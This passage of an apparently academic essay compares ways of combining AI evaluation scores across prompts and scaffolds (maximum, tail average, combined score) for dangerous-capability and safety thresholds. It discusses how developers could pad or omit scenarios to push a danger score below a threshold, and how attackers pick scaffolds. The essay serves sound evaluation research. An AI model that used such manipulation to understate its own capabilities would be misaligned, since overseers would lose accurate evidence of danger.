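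On the rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b shared the highest maximum, 0.74, but their averages over all wordings were only 0.17 and 0.15. Luck from picking the best of so many scores can't explain most of a gap that large. If rhyming were a dangerous capability with a threshold of 0.50, both models would cross it on the maximum but not on the average. Because scores can't be negative, a tail average can't exceed the overall average divided by the share of wordings in the tail, so Falcon's tail average would be below 0.50 if the tail included more than 34% of the wordings.

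### Three metrics for three purposes

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the purpose of an evaluation should decide how to combine the scores. They recommend the maximum to developers who are building one application and can choose its prompt, and advise them to check the chosen prompt on new examples. They recommend the average to developers of language models, who want to show how well a model copes with different phrasings. For a platform that offers many tasks and lets users see the prompts, they propose a combined score:

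combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

The part in brackets lowers the combined score of a model that does far better with its best wording than with its typical one. Falcon's combined score on the rhyming task is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32, and Vicuna's is about 0.30.

*Evalita-LLM* (Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues, 2025) uses all three of these metrics in a benchmark of Italian language tasks. *MEQA* (2025), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives a high mark for reporting all three and a low mark for reporting only the best prompt's accuracy. That is reasonable for a benchmark meant to predict ordinary use, but an attacker is more like the application developer, who needs only one prompt that works.

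### Estimating the whole distribution

Running every question under every wording is expensive. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the full distribution of scores from a small sample. Their method, PromptEval, assumes in its simplest form that

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ))

where θᵢ measures how well wording i works and βⱼ how hard question j is. The evaluator runs a balanced sample of wording–question pairs, fits the θs and βs, and predicts the answers to the pairs that were not run. Combining real and predicted answers gives an estimated score for each wording, and sorting those scores gives the distribution. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, Polo and colleagues estimated quantiles over 100 prompts at the cost of testing two prompts in full.

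Polo and colleagues interpret the 95% quantile as the performance an expert prompt engineer could get from the model, which is close to what a skilled attacker could get. With 100 prompts, a tail average at a 5% share would be the mean of the five highest estimated scores, so it would also reflect how far those prompts exceed the quantile. The extremes are the hardest to estimate. Estimates of the median were accurate after 200 runs, but extreme quantiles usually needed more.

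The simple formula also assumes that a good wording helps on every question. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) tested four language models and found that, on average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the wording and the example. One wording was rarely the best on every example. These interactions partly cancel out in a wording's overall score, but a statistical model fitted to a small sample could still miss an unusually effective prompt.

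### What newer models change

Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models under 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 when answers were scored by the probabilities the model gave to the options. When another language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005. Individual answers still changed between templates. On 50 very hard science questions, human checkers found that Gemma-2's answers were all right or all wrong across the 12 templates only 52% of the time.

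Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a fault of this kind in their own scoring program, which looked for an answer letter only at the start of the response or of its last line. When a prompt asked five small models to reason step by step, their measured accuracy fell from 0.71–0.90 to 0.10–0.20, and changing the scoring program reversed most of the drop. Like a refusal, such a fault lowers the maximum only if it affects the best prompt.

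Small models are still sensitive to some prompt changes. When Karmakar and Chatterjee moved the instruction away from the text to be classified, accuracy fell by 6 to 47 points for all five models on both simple classification tests. The same change had no consistent effect on two reasoning benchmarks. Among ten models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, size did not reliably predict which were more stable.

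The evidence on larger and more recent models is mixed. In a logic test from *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o scored 83.2% on the original questions and 82.3% on equivalent ones, while GPT-5-mini scored 66.6% and 74.1%. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer to both versions only 67% of the time, although some of that disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none was stable on every measure. However, they measured how much the responses changed, and a response can be worded differently and still be correct. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), which tests behaviour instead of ability, reports no reliable change in four models after 262 dilemmas about whether to protect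 a living being or an object first were reworded.

A gap as wide as that between 0.74 and 0.17 may therefore be unusual for a current model with sound scoring. But the list of scenarios affects each rule in the same way whether the scenarios are rewordings, scaffolds, token budgets or fine-tuned versions, and the last three can still produce large differences.

### A combined score that falls as the danger rises

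The combined score isn't monotonic, because it can fall when no scenario's score does. Suppose a model scores 0.10 under nine scenarios and 0.70 under a tenth. Its average is 0.16, which is 0.54 below its maximum, so its combined score is 0.70 × (1 − 0.54) = 0.322. If its score under the tenth scenario rises to 0.90 and the others stay the same, the average rises to 0.18, but the combined score falls to 0.90 × (1 − 0.72) = 0.252. With a danger threshold of 0.30, the model's classification would change from dangerous to safe.

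If the top score is M and the other nine stay at 0.10, the combined score is M × (1.09 − 0.9M), which rises until M reaches about 0.61 and then falls.

| Top score | Average | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

A model that always succeeds under its best scenario thus gets the same combined score as one that succeeds there 21% of the time. Real scores can fall in the range where raising the best score lowers the combined score. If Falcon's best wording had scored 0.90 instead of 0.74, with its other scores unchanged, its combined score on the rhyming task would have been about 0.24 instead of 0.32.

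This rules the combined score out for dangerous capabilities, but it can still serve the purpose Mizrahi and colleagues intended. The operator of a chatbot platform may prefer a model that does moderately well however users phrase a request to one that excels under a single phrasing. That inconsistency doesn't hinder an attacker, who can keep using the phrasing that works best.

An evaluator who wants one number to capture both the peak and the typical score could use a weighted average of the maximum and the mean. With equal weights, the two models above would score 0.43 and 0.54, which ranks them correctly. This rule satisfies all five finance axioms because it averages the ranked scores with the most weight on the highest.

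### Adding and copying scenarios

The finance axioms assume a fixed list of scenarios, but an evaluator chooses the list, so two more requirements are worth testing. First, adding a scenario should not lower the aggregate, because a failed attempt doesn't remove an ability the model has shown elsewhere. Second, copying a scenario should not change the aggregate, because entering the same result twice adds no information.

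Suppose four equally weighted scenarios give scores of 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.20. The table shows what happens when the evaluator adds four scenarios that score zero, or enters the top scenario a second time.

| Rule | Original list | Four zeros added | Second 0.80 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Tail average, 50% share | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Average of the top two | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
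| Mean | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The maximum passes both tests, and the tail average fails them. Adding four zeros doubles the list, so the top half grows from two scenarios to four and includes the 0.40 and the 0.20. Adding a second 0.80 instead makes five scenarios, so the top half is two and a half scenarios and the tail average becomes (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60) / 2.5 = 0.76.

Averaging the top k scores, with k fixed, passes the first test if the list already has at least k scores. A new score either misses the top k or replaces a lower one, so it can't reduce their average. But this rule fails the copying test by a wider margin than the tail average does here, because the second 0.80 replaces the 0.60 entirely.

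Averaging over a fixed share of the scenarios protects against copying only when the evaluator copies every scenario equally often, but evaluators are more likely to copy only some of them.

### Why only the maximum passes both tests

No cleverer way of averaging would pass both tests. Suppose a rule F satisfies monotonicity, ignores the order of the scores and does not change when a scenario is copied. Take three scores with a ≤ m ≤ b. Lowering m to a can't raise the aggregate, and raising m to b can't lower it, so

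F(a, a, b) ≤ F(a, m, b) ≤ F(a, b, b)

The two outer lists contain only a and b, with one of them repeated, so both have the aggregate F(a, b). The middle score therefore has no effect. The same argument works for longer lists, so only the highest and lowest scores can affect the aggregate. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proved a result of this kind in 1951, and *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) gives a simplified proof.

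Suppose the only score is b, and we add a scenario with a lower score a. F(a, b) is at least F(b) by the adding requirement and at most F(b, b) by monotonicity. F(b, b) equals F(b) because the second b is a copy. So F(a, b) = F(b), and only the highest score matters. If the rule also returns the common score when all scenarios score the same, it must be the maximum.

Hurwicz studied choices in which nobody can assign probabilities to the possible states of the world. Averaging over the states with equal weights has a well-known flaw in such cases. *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature* (Gustafsson, 2022) illustrates it with two options. One yields 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, averaging 5, and the other yields 1 and 7, averaging 4. Dividing the second state into two identical ones changes the averages to 4 and 5, which reverses the preference.

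Gustafsson nevertheless rejects the copying requirement, because any rule that meets it along with a few other plausible conditions fails to count some real improvements. The requirement makes the score lists (0.80, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.80, 0.80, 0.20) equivalent, because each is (0.80, 0.20) with one score repeated. But the second list has a higher score in one scenario and the same scores in the other two.

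This objection is strong when chance picks the state, because a second good state improves the prospects. It is weaker when an attacker picks the scenario and can already get 0.80. It still applies in part to attackers who try only a few prompts, since they are more likely to find a strong one if there are two. An evaluator concerned about such attackers has a reason to count strong scenarios, but then needs to know which ones are really different.

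### How an evaluator could exploit each rule

A developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to keep its danger score below the threshold. With a tail average, the easiest way is to add weak scenarios. In the example above, adding twelve zeros instead of four would lower the tail average from 0.70 to 0.25. The developer could do this without inventing results, by writing a dozen prompts that don't elicit the capability. Someone who wants a higher score could enter the 0.80 scenario twice more, which would fill the top half of the list with 0.80s and raise the tail average to 0.80.

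Adding weak scenarios, or a near-copy of the best one that scores no higher, doesn't change the maximum. A developer could lower it only by leaving out the strongest scenario or eliciting it badly. An evaluator could raise it without finding a better scenario by testing many similar ones and benefiting from lucky scores. The average of the top k scores also resists padding with weak scenarios, but a near-copy of the best scenario can raise it, which is at least a cautious error for a safety threshold.

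Leaving scenarios out is harder to detect than padding the list. If a developer publishes the full list, a reader can spot fifty trivial rewordings and recalculate the tail average without them, but can't recalculate the maximum to include a scaffold nobody ran. Taking the maximum therefore prevents manipulation by padding but not by omission. This is no reason to prefer the tail average, because omitting the best scenario lowers that too.

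The choice of scenarios can also distort a result unintentionally. *FormInv* (2026) compares nine models on reworded mathematics problems. GPT-4o tied for the fewest failures when the rewording changed the order of a comparison, but came seventh when the rewording spelled out definitions. Claude Sonnet went from seventh to third. The exact ranks are uncertain, because the most extreme reversals involved groups of only 24 and 26 problems. Still, an evaluator who wrote mostly one kind of rewording could easily favour one model.

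### Grouping similar scenarios

One way to repair the tail average is to split weight among similar scenarios. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) presents such a weighting for benchmarks with overlapping tasks. The method places the tasks in a space where similar ones lie close together and draws a ball of fixed radius around each. Where balls overlap, it divides the shared volume equally among their tasks. A task's weight is its share of the total volume the balls cover. Two identical tasks have the same ball and split its volume, while a task far from all others gets the full volume of its ball.

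Applying this to scenarios solves the copying problem. If the second 0.80 is an exact copy of the first and the four original scenarios are far apart, the two 0.80s each get a weight of one eighth, and the tail average returns to 0.70.

Grouping only partly solves the padding problem. If the four added zeros are all versions of one new prompt, they share one fifth of the total weight, and the tail average falls to 0.64 instead of 0.50. If they are really different prompts, each keeps its full weight, and the tail average still falls to 0.50. Berriaud and Wattenhofer require every item to have a positive weight. That is sensible for a benchmark, but it means a new, unsuccessful scenario can still lower a tail average.

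Sharing weight can also make a strong scenario count for too little. Suppose the evaluator adds three variants of the 0.80 prompt that all score zero. The four related prompts then share the weight that one had before, and the tail average falls from 0.70 to 0.55. Taking the highest score within each group and then the tail average across groups keeps the result at 0.70. Copies and failed variants of an existing scenario then have no effect, and only a new group of weak scenarios can lower the result. This rule still satisfies all five finance axioms.

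Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the measure of similarity to the user, who must therefore decide which scenarios belong together. Grouping prompts by wording or meaning, the obvious choice, can put prompts with very different scores in the same group. Prompts that differ only in using "excludes" or "lacks" would be near-copies, but swapping those words changed one model's accuracy by 46 points. An evaluator could group prompts by their results instead, but then the scores would help determine their own weights. Deleting near-duplicates before testing, as Polo and colleagues did for one set of 100 prompts, avoids that circularity but may discard the prompt that works best.

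### Fixing the list in advance

A simpler fix is to publish the scenarios, their weights and the tail share before testing begins. The evaluator then can't add failed scenarios or copies after seeing the scores, and if the weights are equal, a fixed tail share always covers the same number of scenarios. If the evaluator tests every model on the same list, the tail average can also be used to compare models.

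But whoever writes the list can still pad it beforehand, so it would be better for an outside body to write it than the developer. Even a list written in good faith reflects the models its writers had in mind. Magnini and colleagues tried candidate prompts on six models and dropped any that none of them handled well. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a later model might have done well on a discarded prompt. Polo and colleagues found no templates that consistently worked best across models, so a fixed list can suit one model better than another.

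A fixed list also becomes outdated. If someone publishes a better scaffold after the list is final, attackers can use it immediately, but the official tail average does not include it. Adding it at the next revision makes the new figures hard to compare with the old ones. And if the list has 40 scenarios and the tail share is 10%, the new scaffold will have only about a quarter of the weight in the tail, however effective it is.

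A fixed list of scenarios therefore suits a tail average used to track models over time, as long as the evaluator reruns the old list alongside each revised one. To decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, the evaluator should also test any stronger scenario that appears later and count its score in full.

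## The Systemic Risk Index: taking the worst case per question or per test condition

Even with a fixed list of scenarios, when each scenario covers many questions, an evaluator can either average over the questions and then pick the worst scenario, or pick the worst scenario for each question and then average. The Systemic Risk Index, a public dashboard from September 2026, takes the second approach, and its results suggest how much the choice can matter.

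Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks under the four risks named in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each item appears in several versions, four of which change it only lightly: a paraphrase, a switch between formal and casual language, a new framing such as "How would one do this?", and a follow-up that asks the model whether it is sure. Another version places the request in a simulated deployment, with a system prompt, invented documents and a conversation history. The original wording doesn't count towards the score, because models may have seen it in training.

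Scores run from 0 to 100, and a high score means safe behaviour, so the worst case is the lowest score. The dashboard's average view gives half the weight to the light changes and half to the simulated deployments. Its worst-case view takes the lowest score for each item and averages those. The worst-case figures are 14.8 to 36.6 points below the averages.

| Model | Light changes | Simulated deployments | Average | Worst case per item |
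|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Gemma and Llama have the same average, but Llama's worst case is more than 14 points lower. Llama does about equally well on the light changes and the deployments, so the lower of those two averages is still 72.3. Its worst case per item is half that because different items fail in different versions. (One of the four light changes might average less than 72.3 by itself, but the published table combines them.)

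The index's scores mostly measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it agrees to a harmful request. The index also includes a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, which comes closer to measuring a dangerous capability, but that test doesn't count toward the grades.

### The two orders as an inequality

A small invented example, with scores that again measure danger, shows why the order matters.

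| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Scaffold B | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Best scaffold for each task | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Averaging each scaffold's scores across tasks and then taking the highest average gives 0.50. Taking the highest score on each task and then averaging gives 0.85, so only the second method puts the model above a danger threshold of 0.70.

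The per-task figure can never be the lower one. Let xᵢₜ be the score under scenario i on task t, with T tasks. Then

max over i of (xᵢ₁ + … + xᵢT) / T ≤ (max over i of xᵢ₁ + … + max over i of xᵢT) / T

This inequality is subadditivity, with each task treated as a separate list of scores over the scenarios. The left side is the aggregate of the summed lists, and the right side is the sum of the aggregates, both divided by T. The inequality also holds if a tail average over scenarios replaces the maximum. It reverses for safety scores, where the lowest score is the worst.

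By comonotonic additivity, the two sides are equal if the scaffolds rank in the same order on every task, so the order of the two steps makes no difference. A weaker condition is enough for each rule. The maximum only requires one scaffold to be best on every task. For the tail average, the same scaffolds must make up the tail on every task, but they can be in any order. *Risk Concentration and the Mean-Expected Shortfall Criterion* (2021) defines the tail-average condition as sharing a tail event, and *Partial comonotonicity and distortion riskmetrics* (2025) describes the matching additivity property as characteristic of expected shortfall.

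Summing scores across tasks before or after applying the rule can therefore change the result for one rule but not the other. Suppose five scaffolds score 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.80 on one task and 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.60 on another. The last two scaffolds are the top two on both tasks, but a different one ranks first on each. At a 40% share, the tail average is 0.65 on each task and 1.30 for the summed scores, so the result is the same either way. With the maximum, the result differs, because the separate maxima add up to 1.50 while the highest summed score is 1.40.

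### How far apart the orders can be

Researchers who slightly alter pictures to make image classifiers mislabel them met this problem years earlier, and they often have several methods of attack. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, recommended choosing the best attack for each picture before calculating the error rate. In the extreme case, there are n attacks and n pictures, and each attack works on only one picture, a different one for each attack. Each attack alone produces an error rate of 1/n, but choosing the best attack for each picture produces an error rate of 1, which is n times as high. No larger ratio is possible with nonnegative scores, because the best score on a task is at most the sum of all the scores on it.

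Results from agent scaffolds are less extreme. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to reproduce the computations in published research. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds running the same model on software issues. Both test ordinary ability. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) used 33 of the Cybench hacking exercises, which come closer to testing a dangerous capability.

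| Test | Scaffolds | Solved by the best single scaffold | Solved by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing research, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 35 of 39 | 39 of 39 |
| Reproducing research, GPT-5.4 | 3 | 38 of 39 | 39 of 39 |
| Software issues | 5 | 147 | 184 |
| Hacking exercises, alias2-mini | 4 | 15 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

A model can get the same total score with different scaffolds while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5, for example, solved 82.1% of the 39 research tasks under each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of them.

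Some of these gains would appear even if all the scaffolds were equally good, because using several scaffolds also gives the model several attempts. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on every task under each of five scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, the per-scaffold maximum (the highest of the five averages) approaches the true rate of 0.20, but the per-task maximum (the share of tasks solved at least once) approaches 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. That figure is correct for an attacker who can make five attempts and recognise a success, but it is not evidence that the scaffolds complement each other. An evaluator can test for that by running one scaffold five times and comparing the share of tasks solved at least once.

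The same caution applies to the Systemic Risk Index. It records one score for each version of an item, so the gap between its two views includes ordinary variation between responses.

### Who can choose a scaffold for each task

The per-task order fits an attacker who wants a model's help with several separate jobs and can use scaffold A for one and scaffold B for another, provided they can tell which works or know in advance. But Goodfellow notes that a service may ban an account that tries one attack after another, and that an attacker with little time may have to commit to one method. Anyone with a private copy of the model can avoid the ban by searching offline and then using only the attack that worked.

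The per-scenario order fits a fixed deployment. A company that builds a customer-service product chooses one system prompt and one scaffold, and all its customers use that combination. The order also fits model snapshots if the attacker can obtain only one of them. The bank rules use a single stress period for all classes of risk for a similar reason, since a bank's shares and bonds go through the same crisis at the same time. The earlier advice to combine skills within each scenario before taking the maximum therefore assumes that the attacker must keep the same scaffold.

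For the Systemic Risk Index, taking the worst case for each question first is reasonable if the concern is a person who rewords each harmful request until the model agrees. It is too severe as a forecast of what an ordinary business will see.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also recommends the per-example order, but notes that the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same result. That was true of image classifiers, but the figures of 147 and 184 software issues are not close. An evaluator with results for each task can calculate both figures without running more tests and state which attacker each describes.

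An attacker may exceed even the per-task figure by combining scaffolds within one task. In a test by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, four scaffolds solved 19 of the 33 hacking exercises when they shared findings as they worked, and 17 when they ran side by side without communicating. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the difference is only two exercises and most of the researchers work for the company behind the system. *Position* (2024) makes a similar distinction for image classifiers, between an attacker who picks the best alteration for each picture and one who applies several in sequence.

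### When two harmless skills make a dangerous one

In many attacks, completing one step is useless without the others, but an average over tasks gives credit for each task separately. Suppose an attack has two steps and fails unless both succeed. One model always completes the first step and never the second, so its skills are (1, 0). Another has skills (0, 1). If danger is the chance of completing the attack, each of these models has danger 0, but a model with both skills, (1, 1), has danger 1. This violates subadditivity, which requires the combined danger to be no more than the sum of the separate dangers, which is 0.

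The maximum and the tail average are still subadditive as rules for combining scores. The problem is treating danger as a sum of skills. If Task 1 and Task 2 in the example are the two steps of an attack and succeed independently, the attack succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 under scaffold A and 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 under scaffold B. An attacker who can change scaffolds between the steps succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. Switching raises the average score from 0.50 to 0.85, but makes the complete attack 4.5 times as likely as it is with scaffold B alone.

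A second skill can make the first one useful. The loan portfolio in the earlier example has no such interaction, because holding one loan does not make the other more likely to fail, and the loss on the pair is the sum of the two losses.

Danger can also be subadditive when the skills are alternatives. If an attacker has two ways into a network, with independent success rates of 0.40 and 0.50, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70, less than the sum of 0.90. So the axiom suits alternatives but fails for steps that depend on each other. A user can also split such steps between models by passing one model's output to another, so a model with only the skill for the first step may become dangerous once a different developer releases one with the skill for the second.

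The Systemic Risk Index has a setting where this distinction matters. Users can combine the safety score s with a general capability score c, also out of 100, by choosing a weight w:

combined score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

For any w between 0 and 1, the result is zero, the least safe value, if either s is 0 or c is 100. The formula therefore treats either willingness to do harm or high capability as enough on its own for the greatest danger. Misuse generally requires both. A model that agrees to everything but can do almost nothing would score zero for safety, although it would be of little help to an attacker. A danger score such as (100 − s) × c / 100 would be high only when the model is both willing and able.

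### What the axiom protects against

The best argument for subadditivity is that it keeps the figure for a whole consistent with the figures for its parts. *Expected Shortfall*, a paper that argues for using the tail average rather than the quantile, calls this the key test of a risk measure.

Without this property, a developer could hide a capability by splitting a test, much as the bank in the loan example could cut its capital by splitting its loans. Suppose there are 20 equally weighted scenarios and two sets of tasks. On each set, the model scores 1 under one scenario, which differs between the sets, and 0 under the other 19. The 95% quantile is 0 for each set, because 95% of the scenarios score 0. When the two sets' scores are added, two scenarios score 1 and only 90% score 0, so the 95% quantile is 1. A developer who used the quantile and reported the sets separately would show no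 capability, which can't happen with the maximum or the tail average.

That is a good reason to require any rule that combines scenarios to satisfy the axiom, as long as the quantity can be summed, such as the number of tasks solved. But it is not a reason to believe that two skills, each below its threshold, are safe together. For an attack with several steps, the evaluator should test the whole sequence, or estimate its success under each available combination of scaffolds and then take the maximum.

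Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, share the earlier doubt about mergers, citing Bank of America's 2008 merger with Merrill Lynch. They also note that the guarantee applies to true values, while a bank has only estimates. If both estimates are too low, the combined risk may exceed their sum. Capability scores from weak elicitation have the same problem.

Comonotonic additivity conflicts with thresholds. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (Santos, Righi and Horta, 2022) reviews the result that a monotonic risk measure cannot have this property if it ignores surpluses and isn't always zero. For test scores, the equivalent of such a measure is a report that counts only the amount above a threshold. Suppose a model scores 0.10 above the threshold for hacking and 0.10 below the one for biology in every scenario. The two lists of scores are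 comonotonic because neither varies. The separate reports are 0.10 and 0, which add up to 0.10, but adding the margins first gives 0. The separate reports are more sensible because weakness in biology doesn't make a model worse at hacking.

### When the lowest score comes from a faulty question

Taking the worst case per item also depends on every version fairly testing the same thing. Emmerson and colleagues asked one reviewer, who did not know the models' scores, to compare 96 rewritten items with the originals. The reviewer judged that 80 of them (83%) still tested the same harm. The share was 96% for loss of control but 67% for manipulation, where only half of the paraphrases and changes between formal and casual language passed. These shares are rough because each combination of rewrite type and risk had only eight pairs. The reviewer did not check the new framings or the follow-up questions.

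Faulty versions affect the two views very differently. As an extreme example, suppose each item has five equally weighted versions, each version independently has a 5 in 6 chance of being valid, and a perfectly safe model scores 100 on valid versions and 0 on faulty ones.

| Rule for each item | Average over items |
|---|---|
| Mean of all five versions | 83 |
| Tail average at a 40% share (the lowest two) | 60 |
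| Lowest version | 40 |

A perfectly safe model loses 60 points under the worst-case rule because about 60% of the items have at least one faulty version. The tail average reduces this loss, since one faulty version can take away only half of an item's score. But it would also halve the effect of a single version that exposed a real weakness.

Real faults won't always lower the safety score. A rewrite that makes a request sound more sinister may lead the model to refuse, which raises the score. Averaging can partly cancel faults that push the score in opposite directions, but taking the lowest score keeps only those that make the model look worse.

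For the same reason, an audit of randomly chosen rewrites underestimates the problem. Suppose 17% of rewrites are faulty, and models fail half of the faulty ones and 10% of the valid ones. About half of all failures then come from faulty rewrites. Evaluators should instead audit the rewrites that produced the lowest scores, and replace each faulty rewrite's score with the next-lowest valid score. In a test of dangerous capability, they should do the same for the highest scores, where the typical fault would be a rewrite that gives away part of the answer.

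### A scaffold that dropped the answer options

Scaffolds can also change a test without the evaluator noticing. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four benchmarks that again measure safe behaviour, covering social bias, truthfulness, refusals, and sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers in total.

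Two of the scaffolds, a ReAct loop and a system with a critic that reviews the first answer, changed the pooled safety score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into smaller parts, answers them in separate model calls, and combines the results. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. Under a worst-condition rule, the map-reduce score would be the one reported.

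Part of that fall came from a change in the test. Most of the questions were multiple choice, but the splitting step usually left out the answer options, so the calls that worked on the parts rarely included them. In a separate experiment on matched questions, Gringras found that switching from multiple choice to open answers changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 points. The score on the bias test rose from 94.3% to 99.2%, and the share of answers that resisted sycophancy rose from 33.7% to 53.3%. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so these differences reflect the scoring as well as the format.

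Gringras then gave the options back to every call and repeated 200 of the bias and truthfulness questions with five models.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.5% | 78.5% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.0% | 50.5% | 70.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 84.5% | 67.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.0% | 71.5% | 71.5% |

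Restoring the options recovered 91% of the loss for Opus and none of it for Llama. For Opus, the lowest score would have mostly measured the effect of the missing options. Whether to count that score depends on what it is used for. It is valid for a company that uses this exact scaffold, because that company will get the worse answers, but it is poor evidence that the model itself is less safe.

As on GAIA, the scaffolds ranked differently for different models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8. Testing every model under every scaffold accounts for these differences, but it also makes it more likely that a model's lowest score comes from a broken test. Gringras found the missing options by recording what each call to the model received. Evaluators can run the same check before choosing how to combine the scores.

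## The SHARP study: a tail average on a scale with no fixed unit

Even after an evaluator removes the faulty questions, averaging the remaining scores assumes that equal gaps between scores matter equally. That assumption is hard to defend for ratings of how bad an answer is. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) turned such ratings into a tail average and made it their main metric. Their study measures social harm in answers to many prompts, not a dangerous capability under several elicitation scenarios, and a model could lower its score by refusing to answer. The study is useful here because it reports the same tail average in two units.

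### From ratings to a tail average

Eleven language models each answered 901 socially sensitive prompts once. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) judged every answer without being told which model had written it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also among the eleven models tested. The judges rated four kinds of harm: bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable information.

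Several formulas turn these ratings into one number per prompt. A severity rating from 1 to 10 becomes (rating − 1)/9, so it runs from 0 to 1. Fixed weights then combine the ratings within each kind of harm. For bias, severity and impact get 65% of the weight and the range of groups affected gets 35%. Abhishek and colleagues describe these weights as preferences about risk that others could reasonably set differently.

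To combine the three judges' scores x₁, x₂ and x₃, they use

combined score = τ × log[(e^(x₁/τ) + e^(x₂/τ) + e^(x₃/τ)) / 3], with τ = 0.2

The combined score lies between the mean and the maximum. If two judges give 0.20 and one gives 0.80, the mean is 0.40, the maximum is 0.80 and the combined score is about 0.60.

Each prompt now has four scores, h₁ to h₄, one for each kind of harm. The last two formulas merge them and change the scale:

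H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄)

L = −log(1 − H + 0.000001)

If the four scores were independent probabilities, H would be the probability of at least one kind of harm. The study calls H the any-harm probability but says it is not calibrated against real harm. L is the log-risk, and the main metric is the average L over the worst 5% of the 901 prompts, or about 45 prompts.

| Model | Mean log-risk | Tail average, log-risk | Tail average, probability scale |
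|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 0.772 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 0.962 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 0.965 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 0.967 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 0.998 |

### How much the tail adds to the mean

Abhishek and colleagues conclude that models with similar means can have quite different tails. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher tail average. This is the only one of the 55 pairs of models that the mean and the tail average rank in opposite orders, and the 95% intervals for the two tail averages overlap (3.30 to 4.25 for Claude and 3.15 to 3.83 for Gemini).

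The study's summary mentions more than twofold differences in the tail between models with similar average risk, but the published log-risk figures show no such pair. Where two models' means are within 10% of each other, their tail averages are within 14%. The study also presents gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a case where the tail changes the decision, but they rank seventh and eighth under both rules.

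Even the claim that models differ more in their tails than in their means depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. From the best model to the worst, the mean rises by 2.0 and the tail average by 6.7. As a ratio, the mean rises about 14-fold and the tail average only 5-fold.

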